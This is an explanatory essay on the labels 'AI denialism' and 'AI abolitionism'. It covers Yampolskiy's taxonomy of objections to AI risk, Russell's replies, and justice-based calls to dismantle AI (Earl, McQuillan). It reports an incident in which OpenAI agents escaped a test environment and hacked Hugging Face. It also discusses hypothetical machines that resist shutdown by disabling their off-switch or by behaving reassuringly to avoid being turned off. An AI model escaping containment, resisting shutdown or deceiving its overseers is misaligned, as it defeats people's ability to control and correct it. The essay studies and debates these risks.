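# "AI denialism" and "AI abolitionism": what each position claims and what it asks society to do

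## What "AI denialism" and "AI abolitionism" mean, and who uses the words

"AI denialism" and "AI abolitionism" are labels used in the public argument over artificial intelligence, and each covers two different views. Some writers use "AI denialism" to mean dismissing the dangers of AI, while others use it to mean dismissing the technology itself. AI abolitionists want to get rid of AI. Some want to stop it because it could wipe out humanity, and others want to dismantle it because of what it already does to workers, minorities and the environment.

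The danger in question is mostly catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Existential risk is the possibility of human extinction or its equivalent. The worst fears concern superintelligence, AI that would greatly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a looser term, usually for AI that matches humans across most kinds of mental work. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Many of these now run as AI agents, which use tools such as a browser or a code runner to carry out many steps towards a goal.

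### Denialism and scepticism

The word "denialism" comes from disputes over science. *How the growth of denialism undermines public health* (McKee and Diethelm, BMJ, 2010) applies it to groups whose views contradict the available evidence. The standard example is Thabo Mbeki, who disputed the scientific consensus that HIV causes AIDS while he was president of South Africa. His policies kept antiretroviral drugs from thousands of HIV-positive mothers, and Skeptical Science's *The 5 characteristics of scientific denialism* cites an estimate of more than 330,000 deaths.

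A sceptic can name a finding that would change her mind, and changes it when the finding arrives, while a denialist rejects the evidence whatever it shows. *Science and the public* (2016) illustrates the difference with case studies and offers researchers guidelines for telling legitimate criticism from bad-faith harassment. The NESS (2014), a sceptics' site, places scepticism and denialism on one spectrum with no clear boundary. It adds that people judge others' doubt against their own, so anyone who doubts more than they do looks like a denier and anyone who doubts less looks like a believer.

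Applied to AI, the word has two senses. Risk denial is the claim that catastrophic risk from AI is unreal or too small to act on. The technology journalist Casey Newton had this in mind in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026). OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment that July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and some of Newton's readers told him that the whole affair was marketing. (The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had classified arguments against AI risk years before.)

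Capability denial is the claim that AI systems are far less capable than advertised, or have stopped improving. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, Mounk finds three degrees of "AI denialism" in the American press, the first being articles that portray chatbots as incompetent at basic tasks. Louis Rosenberg, who runs an AI company, wrote *The rise of AI denialism* against pundits who said that progress had stalled.

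The two senses are easy to confuse because one can support the other. If AI systems barely work, they are unlikely to take over the world. But the reverse doesn't follow, because a person can think AI is extremely capable and still expect people to keep control of it.

McKee and Diethelm applied "denialism" to beliefs that the evidence contradicts, and some statements about AI fit that description. OpenAI itself has acknowledged the attack on Hugging Face, so a reader who insists that nothing really happened is rejecting evidence. But the claim that AI may one day kill everyone is a forecast, and people who know the technology well disagree about it. Calling Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie denialists therefore treats an open question as settled. They are two Montreal academics and a Google vice-president, and in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* they worry that a focus on distant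 extinction may keep society from dealing with AI's dangers today.

Suspicion of motives is also a weaker sign of denial here than in the older disputes, because AI companies sell the product they warn about. The geneticist Sean B. Carroll put questioning scientists' motives second on his list of the features of denialism, which The NESS reproduces. Newton likens his readers' talk of marketing to the claim that climate scientists are motivated by money. But in *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) also acknowledges the problem, calling the companies flawed messengers, open to charges of marketing and of seeking rules that suit them. He discloses in his columns that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a leading AI developer.

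People nearly always use "denialist" to describe their opponents. Singal, in *A Response To Critics Of My AI Article*, applies "artificial intelligence denialism" to part of the political left, and thinks moral outrage has influenced how two prominent critics, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, judge AI's usefulness. Bender rejects the term, as does Mind Matters' opinion piece *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026), on the grounds that it smears thoughtful critics as mentally disordered. According to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, the milder word "sceptic" also carries a stigma in AI policy circles, where people who raise doubts apologise for sounding like sceptics.

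### Abolition and its two grounds

To abolish an institution is to end it rather than reform it. The movement against slavery gave the word its political force, since abolitionists wanted no slaveholders at all, however kind. In the United States, the Thirteenth Amendment of 1865 ended slavery except as a punishment for crime. Anti-prison activists later adopted the word, arguing that imprisonment continued part of what slavery had been. They want to replace prisons with other ways of dealing with harm, and they distrust reforms that would keep prisons in place. In *Slavery is Freedom*, a hostile polemic, Greenfield complains that activists extended the word from slavery to police and prisons, then to borders and even the US Senate, until it lost its specific meaning.

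People who call for abolition on grounds of justice apply this reasoning to AI. They demand that AI be dismantled as an institution because of the harm it already does. The British academic Dan McQuillan is among those who make this case. A guarantee that AI will never escape human control would do little to satisfy them, because they object to what people do with AI while it is under human control.

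Some people demand a stop to the most advanced AI because it could kill or disempower humanity. A convincing proof of safety would, at least in principle, remove their reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky is the person most closely associated with this demand. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation devoted to the risk of extinction from AI, and in March 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for the world to shut AI down.

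A January 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good, uses "abolitionist" in this second sense. Its author, who signs as H.F., calls Yudkowsky perhaps the best-known AI abolitionist outside those circles, but adds that even he would not say AGI should never be built. H.F. was defending a future that went much further, in which humans remain the dominant intelligent species for more than ten thousand years, AI hardly advances beyond its level at the time, and nobody uploads minds or greatly extends life. By 15 January H.F. had added in a note that permanently stalling technology no longer seemed a realistic option and that even a long pause might not be feasible.

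One forum post is weak evidence of a settled usage. Web searches found no text that sets "AI denialism" and "AI abolitionism" side by side, so the two are not an established pair of opposites as "boosters" and "doomers" are. The positions can also overlap. Singal counts Bender, a committed opponent of AI, among the denialists.

### Two questions

The positions are easier to tell apart if we ask separately whether catastrophic risk from AI is serious and whether AI development should stop. People have given all four combinations of answers.

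*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examines *The Problem*, a 2025 text in which MIRI predicts that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would disempower and wipe out humanity. As a remedy, MIRI proposes a global "off switch", an international arrangement able to halt AI development.

The investor Marc Andreessen says no to both. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published by his firm a16z in 2023, he describes the fear of AI as the latest in a line of moral panics about new technology, including electric lighting, cars and radio. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter in AI researcher Andrew Ng's newsletter The Batch, reaches a similar conclusion in a different tone. It is respectful towards people who sincerely fear extinction, though it deeply disagrees with them, and its angry criticism is only of organisations that poll the public to find which anti-AI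 messages work.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts the risk and wants to keep building AI. Links' *The silent bomb* summarises his September 2026 essay as calling on the industry to slow its race and proposing three steps: independent evaluators inside the laboratories, a common standards body, and an international agreement that includes China.

The remaining combination is opposition to AI without fear of extinction. Bender, a computational linguist, rejects the outlook she thinks boosters and doomers share, and in *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (2026) she declines to contribute anything to the project of "AI", a term she keeps in quotation marks. She sides with organisers who fight data centres and with workers who resist having the technology imposed on them. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies AI's effects on marginalised communities, defends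 a right to refuse to build harmful systems, and Oldenburg and Papyshev find no fear of extinction in its programme.

| | Stop or refuse AI development | Continue AI development |
|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophic risk is serious** | MIRI: an international "off switch" | Dario Amodei: a slower race under outside checks |
| **Catastrophic risk is not serious, or is the wrong worry** | Bender: resist the "AI" project because of present harms; DAIR: a right not to build | Marc Andreessen: the fear is a moral panic, so keep building |

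Bender and DAIR fit their category less well than the others fit theirs. Bender asks for data and labour rules that would constrain the companies, and DAIR refuses particular harmful systems. Neither position amounts to asking for a law against all AI development. The AI Now Institute, a research body critical of the industry, is further from abolition. The institute's *The AGI Mythology* treats the promise of imminent AGI as a myth that makes AI's present course look inevitable, and urges people to contest that course.

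Some positions draw on both sets of reasons. The Chicago Crusader's *Outlaw AI's 'Jim Code' Now*, an editorial of October 2026, endorses both the extinction warnings and a move in Congress to ban superintelligence. Most of the editorial is about racial harms, such as wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition, and it demands a civil rights law for AI.

"Stop" can mean a pause, a moratorium or a ban. A pause stops work for a set time. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A moratorium lasts until someone has met stated conditions. A ban is a legal prohibition, permanent or not. Campaigners use the words loosely. For example, Links describes an international statement, with tens of thousands of signatures, that demands a "ban" on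 superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely and under control, which fits the definition of a moratorium.

A legislator who wants to stop only the most advanced AI must also say which systems those are. One method is a compute threshold, a legal limit on the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as a trigger for regulation. Oldenburg and Papyshev object that using such a figure equates computing power with danger and leaves out how people use a system after its release.

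### Objections to sorting people into camps

Writers have been dividing the AI debate into camps for years. *AI Risks*, a 2023 essay by Schneier and Nathan Sanders, describes three: doomsayers, reformers and warriors. The warriors talk about AI in terms of national security and competition with China. They don't fit neatly into the two-question table because their main concern is who gets the technology first. The names are not neutral either, since Schneier and Sanders say they agree with the reformers.

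*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) discusses the most common division, between people who work on present social harms ("Ethics") and people who work on keeping powerful AI under control ("Alignment"). It starts with the Future of Life Institute's letter, which drew more than 30,000 signatures and an angry response from researchers who thought it gave too little attention to harms already happening. The paper describes the stereotypes of both groups in order to challenge them.

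Bristow and colleagues conclude that some of the difference is real. Alignment researchers generally expect that uncontrollable autonomous systems will become possible if the technology keeps developing, while Ethics researchers give this a negligible probability for the foreseeable future. Bristow and colleagues trace many of the later quarrels over urgency, money and good faith to that disagreement, which is close to the table's first question. They also find a difference of values. Alignment researchers lean towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, and Ethics researchers towards protecting those who carry the heaviest burdens now. Yet both groups distrust the technology companies and support many of the same policies. Many people belong to neither group, including open-source developers, security professionals and accelerationists (who want AI to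 advance as fast as possible). Both the political left and right include people who worry about uncontrollable AI and people who are indifferent to it.

Bristow and colleagues object to camps partly on grounds of accuracy and partly because of their consequences. Once people sort themselves into opposed groups, they argue, it becomes easier to stereotype an opponent, and there are fewer "surprising validators", people who lend an argument credibility because nobody expected them to agree with it. They fear that AI policy could then end in deadlock instead of regulation, as with climate and Covid-19. They draw this warning by analogy from research on political conflict in general and do not measure the damage in the AI debate itself. One of their remedies is to test disputed claims empirically wherever possible. That would help more with capability denial, where experiments can settle a good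 deal, than with forecasts of extinction.

Oldenburg and Papyshev compare one manifesto from each of three groups: existential-risk proponents (MIRI), accelerationists (Andreessen) and critical AI scholars (DAIR). They compare each manifesto's picture of the future, its social values, its view of science and the room it leaves for human choice. They object that all three groups treat the future as fixed unless society adopts one radical remedy, whether a global halt, free markets or grassroots resistance. They think this narrows the options governments consider, and they would rather judge policies by observable results and adjust them as evidence comes in.

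The criticism fits the tone of manifestos, which seldom hedge, but one text is thin evidence about a whole movement, and Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves call their study a snapshot. "Deterministic" is also a strange word for MIRI's position, since MIRI warns that disaster will follow unless governments act, which assumes that they can. The description of the third group, critical scholars, is not very consistent either. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe them as fatalists who suggest that governance is futile, but also as supporters of regulation whose work informed the European Union's AI Act.

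## 2014 to 2022: denial of AI risk is named and its arguments are classified

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that intelligence and goals are independent, so a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, even one as pointless as making paperclips. He called this the orthogonality thesis. He also argued, building on a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, that a machine can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, gathers resources and protects its goal from change. This is called instrumental convergence. If Bostrom was right on both points, a superintelligent machine could wipe out humanity without hating anyone, because people were in the way of its goal.

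Many AI researchers didn't believe this. In 2009 a panel of the AAAI, a professional association for AI researchers, had already expressed scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about any large-scale loss of control. After Bostrom's book the dispute became ruder. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes people who called the worry "luddite", "paranoid" and "pseudoscientific". In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to AI "alarmists". That September Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had co-written an early paper on AI safety, wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that the experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. Six weeks later Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that they were worried. Russell was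 hard to dismiss as an outsider because he had written a leading AI textbook.

At this stage it wasn't obvious whether "denialism" meant dismissing AI risk or warning about it. Debunking Denialism's *Harbingers of Doom Part III Luddism and Computational Eschatology* (2016) reviews the book *Here Be Dragons*, in which the Swedish mathematical statistician Olle Häggström discussed AI among other potentially dangerous technologies. The reviewer praised Häggström's mathematics but brought up the failure of past AI predictions. So a website that existed to fight denialism treated the person warning about AI as the one at odds with science. Häggström has since written, in *Announcing "Crunch Time for Humanity"*, that the book's chapter on AI is very much out of date, though he still thinks the risks are enormous.

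Yampolskiy dates his first use of "AI risk denier" to a 2015 paper. Russell also wrote of "a kind of denialism" in the AI community. He meant researchers who denied that their field would ever achieve its long-term goals, and he compared them to a bus driver who heads for a cliff while assuring the passengers that the fuel will run out first. Their view is closer to capability denial than to risk denial.

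In July 2019 Häggström discussed "AI risk denialism" with the academic John Danaher on Danaher's podcast, Philosophical Disquisitions. They asked why some people deny the problem and how strong AI scepticism differs from weak. They evidently didn't consider every objection a case of denialism, because they first spent about 26 minutes on weaknesses in Omohundro's and Bostrom's theory. For example, a machine's goals might be incoherent, or there might be objective moral truths that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover and follow.

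### Yampolskiy's six categories

Yampolskiy used both "skepticism" and "denialism" for his 2021 paper. *AI Risk Skepticism* lists "AI Risk Denialism" among its keywords, and a copy on PhilArchive, an archive of philosophy papers, apparently had that phrase as its title. He defines denial as dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk, adapting the definition from Wikipedia's article on climate change denial. By this definition, anyone who denies that existing AI systems pose risks is a denier. He thinks "skepticism" is the reasonable word for doubts about future superintelligence, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a system that doesn't exist. He doesn't keep to this distinction, since later in the paper he calls the risk from uncontrolled AI undeniable and discusses how to reduce "AI risk denialism" among researchers.

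He sorts about three dozen objections into six categories. The table lists arguably the strongest objection in each category, leaving out three classic objections that need more space.

| Category | Objection | Yampolskiy's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Nobody can see a path from current AI to AGI. | Then researchers need all the time they can get, and current systems don't seem to have reached their limits. |
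| Technical | AI can stay a tool, like satellite navigation, and need not become an independent agent. | The boundary is fuzzy, and it shifts as tools gain abilities. |
| AI safety | Safety research is impossible until there is a superintelligence to experiment on. | Researchers have already published a good deal of it. |
| Ethical | A malevolent AI is no worse than a malevolent human. | A more intelligent attacker can do more harm and is harder to defeat. |
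| Bias | Most AI researchers aren't worried. | This misrepresents their views, and a majority can't decide what is true. |
| Miscellaneous | Regulation will prevent problems. | Laws against hacking, viruses and spam have worked poorly. |

Later events support the reply about tools, since companies now run many of their models as agents. The reply about safety research is much weaker, because a large number of papers doesn't prove that their methods would work on a superintelligence. "Bias" is an odd name for a category of arguments, because it describes the people who make them and leaves open whether the arguments are right.

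Yampolskiy also suggests why people become sceptics. Some have no training in AI. Others are experts in building AI but not in making it safe, and he compares them to a cement expert who gives opinions on where to put the emergency exits. Members of sceptics' societies doubt things by habit. Some commentators have never read the literature on AI risk, or have met only weak versions of its arguments. Some researchers and executives have careers and fortunes that depend on AI, much as tobacco companies depended on cigarettes. He also cites psychological biases such as optimism, and notes the risk researcher Seth Baum's suggestion that people may reject the idea of superintelligence because it threatens their sense of self-worth. Yampolskiy acknowledges that he, as a safety researcher, would benefit if his own field flourished.

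This list has a problem. If we discount both outsiders and most AI researchers, almost nobody is left to judge the risk except safety researchers, and many of them presumably chose the field because they were already worried.

Some evidence supports the explanation from ignorance. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts using statements based on Yampolskiy's objections. Of these, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and the least concerned experts were the least familiar with such concepts. But this is a correlation, and people may read about AI safety because they are already worried. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed took part, and most of the safety researchers who did came from a single fellowship programme.

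Yampolskiy thinks ignorance is a large part of the problem, so his main remedy is education. He repeats advice from communication research to mention credible people who have spoken about the risk, such as Stephen Hawking, and to avoid overly vivid disaster scenarios. He takes from Baum the idea that spreading misinformation should damage a person's reputation. He also suggests that juries of scientists from other fields should weigh the evidence on particular claims. This is perhaps his best proposal, because neither side would control the outcome, although it partly conflicts with his complaint about non-experts.

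### What the 2023 survey changed

Two years later Yampolskiy and Vemir Ambartsoumean, an independent researcher, published a longer survey with the same main title, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023). They sort objections by the mistake they see in the reasoning. One category covers arguments that we needn't worry about something because we are unsure about it. Another covers arguments that use the history of technology to predict a future that may not resemble it. The most original is "negative anthropocentricism", the assumption that machines will never have certain qualities because those qualities belong only to humans. For example, some sceptics claim that a machine can't be intelligent without a body, a childhood and a culture. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that a program with no body could still do great harm through the internet, by hiring people or moving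 money.

Grouping objections by the mistake they are thought to contain makes it easier to see that different objections share a weakness. But it assumes that every objection is mistaken, which is the point in dispute.

The 2023 survey also distinguishes denialism from scepticism differently. In 2021 the distinction depended on whether the AI in question already existed. In the survey, a denialist dismisses the danger, while a sceptic accepts that there is some danger but doubts its extent and wants more research. A person who studies the arguments carefully and concludes that the risk is negligible is therefore a denialist, however good her reasons are. The survey doesn't keep to this distinction in its conclusion. In 2021 Yampolskiy wanted people to call out "AI risk denialism", whereas Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy conclude that people should call out "AI risk skepticism".

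They report a selection effect that counts against their own side. People who find the introductory arguments for AI risk unconvincing tend to stop there, so the deeper arguments reach mainly those who already believe. Believers then notice that nearly everyone who knows the deeper arguments agrees with them, which feels like confirmation. The same effect could produce the correlation Field found between knowledge and concern, even if the arguments were poor.

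### Three objections and Russell's replies

The most common objection is that superintelligence is many decades or even centuries away. On this view, researchers can't know what it will be like, work on its safety will probably be wasted, and the money should go to problems that exist now. Andrew Ng thought the future was too uncertain for such concerns to be useful, and a popular version of the objection was that they were like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

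Russell thinks the analogy is false because nobody is trying to overcrowd Mars, while companies and governments are already spending heavily on more capable AI. He instead compares AI development to a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people will breathe there. He also thinks a danger doesn't have to be imminent to deserve attention.

This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses a danger because it is distant. But people who plan a Mars colony know that the colonists will need air, whereas AI researchers didn't know how anyone would build a superintelligence. The computer scientist Michael Littman, whom Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, compared early safety work to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. The economist Robin Hanson similarly argued in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, that people need a particular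 reason to spend resources early, because they will know more about the problem later and won't have those resources then.

One such reason would be that safety research might take a long time. If superintelligence is twenty years away and making it safe takes thirty years of research, the work is already late, but if the research takes five years, waiting is sensible. Nobody knew either number, so Russell's reply supports doing some research early but doesn't establish how much.

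Yampolskiy tried to get around this uncertainty with a calculation. He wrote that even a tiny probability of superintelligence is decisive once we multiply it by the infinite value of the universe. But any probability above zero gives the same infinite answer, so a one-in-a-trillion chance counts as much as an even chance, and the evidence makes no difference. The calculation would also justify unlimited spending on every other danger that might end everything. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy repeat it in 2023, but concede in a footnote that it resembles Pascal's Wager (the argument that a slight chance of infinite reward makes it worth believing in God) and may be weak.

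A second objection is that a machine has no drive to harm us. Yann LeCun, then a senior AI researcher at Facebook, argued that evolution gave humans their desire for power and resources, and that engineers have no reason to build that desire into AI. He mocked the idea that a robot sent to get coffee would destroy everything in its path. He said engineers would have to be extremely talented to build such a robot and extremely stupid to leave out the obvious safeguards.

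Russell lists "Just don't put in 'human' goals like self-preservation" among the flawed suggestions for making AI safe. The suggestion fails because of instrumental convergence. Suppose a robot's only objective is to get coffee, and it can predict the consequences of its actions. It can't get coffee if someone switches it off, so it will protect itself even though no engineer gave it a survival instinct.

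Russell's argument applies best to a system that pursues a fixed objective as far as it can, plans ahead and includes itself in the plan. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, expected advanced AI to rely on rules of thumb, as people do, rather than maximise an objective so strictly. The argument gives engineers a reason to expect trouble if they install no safeguards, but it doesn't prove that LeCun's safeguards would fail.

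Other versions of the objection are easier to answer. Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society, argued that computers have no emotions and therefore lack the aggression needed to wipe out humanity. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the reply that a heat-seeking missile has no aggression either. This answers Shermer's argument but not LeCun's, because engineers design missiles to hit things.

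The third classic objection is that we could always switch the machine off. Jeff Hawkins, an inventor and brain researcher, accepted that a self-copying machine could do great harm on a computer network, but thought people could always shut the network down, even if doing so was painful. Russell extends the coffee argument to reply that a machine has a reason to disable its switch in advance if being shut down would prevent it from achieving its objective. He adds that people can't expect to foresee every move of something more intelligent than they are. The journalist Kelsey Piper added that such a machine might behave reassuringly so that nobody would try to switch it off. Yampolskiy points to computer viruses, which people still can't simply turn off even though they are far less capable than a superintelligence.

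But Russell assumes a machine that can already outwit its operators. He says much less about the weaker machines that would come before it, which people could switch off and study. Engineers may see many small failures and learn from them if AI improves gradually, but they may not see any if it improves in a sudden leap. The off-switch argument gives no way to know which will happen. The comparison with viruses is also imperfect, since viruses survive on millions of computers with different owners, while an AI that can run only in a large data centre would be easier to find and unplug.

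Experts still disagreed about all three objections in 2025. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 35% agreed that we can always turn off AI that behaves badly, but 51% expected sufficiently advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. 77% thought that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19% must have said both that AGI is too distant to worry about and that researchers should be concerned, so accepting a classic objection doesn't make someone a denier.

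### The comparison with climate denial

Yampolskiy compares denial of AI risk to denial of climate change, which delayed action by governments. He thinks delay could be more harmful with AI. He writes that a very fast jump from human-level to superhuman machine intelligence would be like the Earth warming by 100 degrees in a week instead of a few degrees in a century.

The comparison holds for motives, because AI companies have a financial reason to resist regulation, just as oil companies had one to play down climate change. It also holds for timing, because in both cases a government that waits for certainty may act too late.

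The comparison with climate denial fails when it comes to evidence. By 2014 climate scientists had long records of temperature and carbon dioxide, models they could check against those records, and a settled consensus that humans were warming the planet. People who worried about superintelligence had arguments about how such a machine would behave. Those arguments may be correct, but nobody could check them against a real superintelligence. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy acknowledge part of this difference, noting that climate scientists can make measurements and predictions with more confidence.

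There was no consensus either. According to Field, Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while LeCun puts it at effectively zero. In a large survey by the research group AI Impacts, about 40% of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of more than 10%. People who took the risk seriously also questioned the arguments for it. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is a long interview with Garfinkel about Bostrom's case and about what follows if AI progresses smoothly instead of in leaps. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, carried the interview on its website.

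Yampolskiy's evidence for a consensus is mostly agreement within the AI safety community and open letters signed by thousands of people. Yet he also writes that most mainstream AI researchers were sceptical, and that AI safety therefore developed outside academia. When sceptics appeal to this majority, he answers that scientists don't settle facts by voting. That's true, but he can't define denial as contradicting a scientific consensus and then treat the opinion of most scientists in the field as irrelevant.

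"Denialism" was therefore the wrong word for most doubts about superintelligence between 2014 and 2022. Yampolskiy's first instinct, to call them scepticism, was better. He didn't need the stronger word to argue for action, because he also appeals to the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious or irreversible harm even when nobody has proved the causal link. A government can accept that principle and still regard the doubters as reasonable. The comparison has persisted despite these problems. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, Bregman likens "AI denial" on today's political left to climate denial on the right twenty years earlier.

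### What the doubters wanted from governments

Most doubters wanted governments to make no special rules for advanced AI. In 2017 IBM told the US Congress that the real disaster would be to abandon or hold back the technology before it reached its potential. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said that nobody would have refused to invent the telephone because criminals might use it, and that society would build it and then police the misuse. Other opponents of regulation wanted governments to deal with risks as they arose, or to leave them to the market, because they believed rules based on speculation would slow useful inventions.

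This was reasonable for harms that people can notice and repair, such as telephone fraud, but it was a poor answer to Bostrom, who worried about a mistake that nobody could correct. Some doubters did want narrower regulation. The computer scientist Peter Bentley, who dismissed the idea of runaway AI, asked for new safety rules and certification for each use of AI where a failure could hurt people, such as driverless cars.

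They also saw no reason to prioritize safety research. The 2009 panel had recommended telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were, and Hanson thought it was the wrong time to put much effort into the problem. Others preferred to spend the money on harms that AI was already causing, an argument that became much more prominent after 2022.

Yampolskiy wanted more money for safety research, a regulator for algorithms modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, and perhaps a temporary moratorium on AGI research, like the one on human cloning, while other AI research continued. He also wanted developers to have to prove that their AI was safe, but he doubted that anyone could, and compared the task to proving that a particular pit bull is safe with everybody. If regulators applied this standard strictly to AGI, the result would be close to a ban. He did not say who would enforce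 the moratorium, or how they would distinguish AGI research from other AI research.

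## From 2021: the call to abolish AI as an unjust institution

Courts across the United States use software that scores defendants on how likely they are to reoffend, and judges consult the scores when they set bail or pass sentence. The news organisation ProPublica examined the scores in Broward County, Florida, and found that the software wrongly marked Black defendants as likely future criminals twice as often as white defendants. One response is to correct the software until its errors affect both groups equally. From about 2021, some academics and activists argued that this could make things worse, because courts would go on locking people up based on predictions and could now say the predictions were fair.

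They took this reasoning from the movement to abolish prisons. Waging Nonviolence's *10 reasons to resist AI*, a left-wing overview from June 2026, applies it to the Florida scores. It accepts that court software should at least not be racist, but argues that removing the bias doesn't change the system's purpose of putting people in cages.

Face recognition raises the same difficulty. Software that often confuses Black faces leads to wrongful arrests, but making it more accurate also makes Black people easier to watch. *Dismantling the apparatus of domination?*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, asks whether progressive demands of this kind change a system or only fix its flaws and so help it last.

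The reasoning depends on a broad definition of AI. Abolitionists use the word for the software together with the police forces, companies, contracts and beliefs around it. Engineers could repair AI if it were only software, but nobody can correct the other parts by adjusting a model.

Fairer software probably entrenches a system in some cases and not in others. A police force that has answered the charge of racism may well keep its cameras longer. But a less biased score could also lead a judge to release someone she would otherwise have jailed.

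### Earl's "abolitionist AI"

In *Towards an Abolitionist AI* (2021), Charles Earl, who worked at the software company Automattic, defines abolition as destroying and then rebuilding the structures that impede liberation. His definition follows the geographer Ruth Wilson Gilmore, known for her work on Californian prisons.

He argues that AI has made racism more efficient because companies profit from tracking and manipulating people. His examples include predictive policing (software that forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them), algorithmic sentencing, systems that limit Black people's access to healthcare and credit, and military AI. He also blames the way software companies hire and promote people.

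Earl looks for an alternative in historically Black colleges and universities. They teach 9% of Black undergraduates in the US but produce 37% of Black graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, so they could influence what a generation of Black computer scientists is willing to build. But much of their research money comes from the military. Earl examines about $15 million that Howard University received for computing research in 2020. Half came from the Department of Defense for work on biometrics and cyber defence, and 1% went to research on online abuse of Black people.

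He wants these colleges to hold meetings on abolitionist computing, give communities tools for auditing software, and teach students how to judge what nobody should build. These proposals would leave much AI in place, and some of the tools he recommends, such as classifiers that detect racist remarks, are themselves AI. He doesn't explain how a college could turn down military money and still pay its researchers.

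### McQuillan, from councils to "decomputing"

Dan McQuillan, who lectures in computing at Goldsmiths, University of London, goes further. His book *Resisting AI* came out in 2022, about six months before ChatGPT, and was mostly about software that governments and companies use to sort people. He explains in *Deep Learning and Human Disposability* (2022), an article he adapted from the book, that governments that cut public services after the 2008 financial crash still had to meet rising demand. AI appealed to them because it could rank people and separate those who "deserved" help from those who didn't. He regards this as a form of rationing.

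McQuillan's clearest example is NarxCare, a US system that uses medical and other records to score each patient's risk of misusing opioids. Vets often prescribe opioids for sick dogs in the owner's name, and the system has counted those prescriptions against the owner. It has also treated being a survivor of sexual abuse as a sign of likely addiction. Because of these scores, hospitals and doctors have refused painkillers to people with serious conditions such as endometriosis. An engineer could remove the dogs' prescriptions from the data, but patients would still lose treatment because of a correlation they can't see or challenge. McQuillan calls this an "algorithmic state of exception", in which a decision has the force of law without the law's protections.

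He expects such systems eventually to help decide who lives and who dies, and borrows the philosopher Achille Mbembe's term "necropolitics" for this. The evidence for this claim is much weaker. He cites British guidelines that gave people with autism or learning disabilities low priority for ventilators early in the Covid-19 pandemic. But people wrote those guidelines, and by his own account none of the hundreds of AI tools for the disease made any real difference. The example suggests that officials can treat some lives as expendable without AI, but it isn't evidence about whether AI would make them more likely to do so.

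McQuillan rejects regulation because he thinks it accepts in advance the systems it regulates. He proposes workers' councils and people's councils, in which the people who live with a system would question and restrain it. In *Post-Humanism, Mutual Aid* (2021), he still hoped such councils could reclaim machine learning, but he later put more emphasis on what he calls decomputing.

McQuillan's *A Just Transition Means Resisting AI* describes decomputing as refusing to depend on large-scale computing infrastructure, and preferring democratic decisions to automated ones and shared resources to a world of data assets. In Hendrix (2025), *Is an Anti-Fascist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Possible?*, he told the editor of Tech Policy Press that he had turned his attention to infrastructure because generative AI needs so much more energy, water and land than older systems. McQuillan's *AI,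 Decomputing and the Interregnum* (2026) connects decomputing with degrowth, the movement to organise economies around social and environmental needs instead of growth. He also rejects the liberal hope that national control of digital technology would solve the problem.

McQuillan takes two of his models from factories. In the 1970s, workers at Lucas Aerospace, a British arms manufacturer, drew up a plan to make kidney dialysis machines, wind turbines and hybrid vehicles instead. More recently, workers occupied a GKN axle factory in Florence that a hedge fund wanted to close, and raised money to make cargo bikes and solar panels. McQuillan admits that the Lucas plan failed and that such plans need political power.

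Nathan Schneider finds the same weakness in his review of *Resisting AI*. He is sympathetic, but thinks that improvised assemblies have achieved very little in recent years, and he notes that no notable ones formed to oppose ChatGPT. The closest thing to a major victory over corporate AI was the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which a conventional union organised.

McQuillan mostly writes of "resisting" AI, and other people supply the stronger word. Schneider calls the book's central point abolitionist, and the podcaster Alina Utrata called her episode with him *Abolish AI!!*

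### Tacheva and colleagues' "AI abolition"

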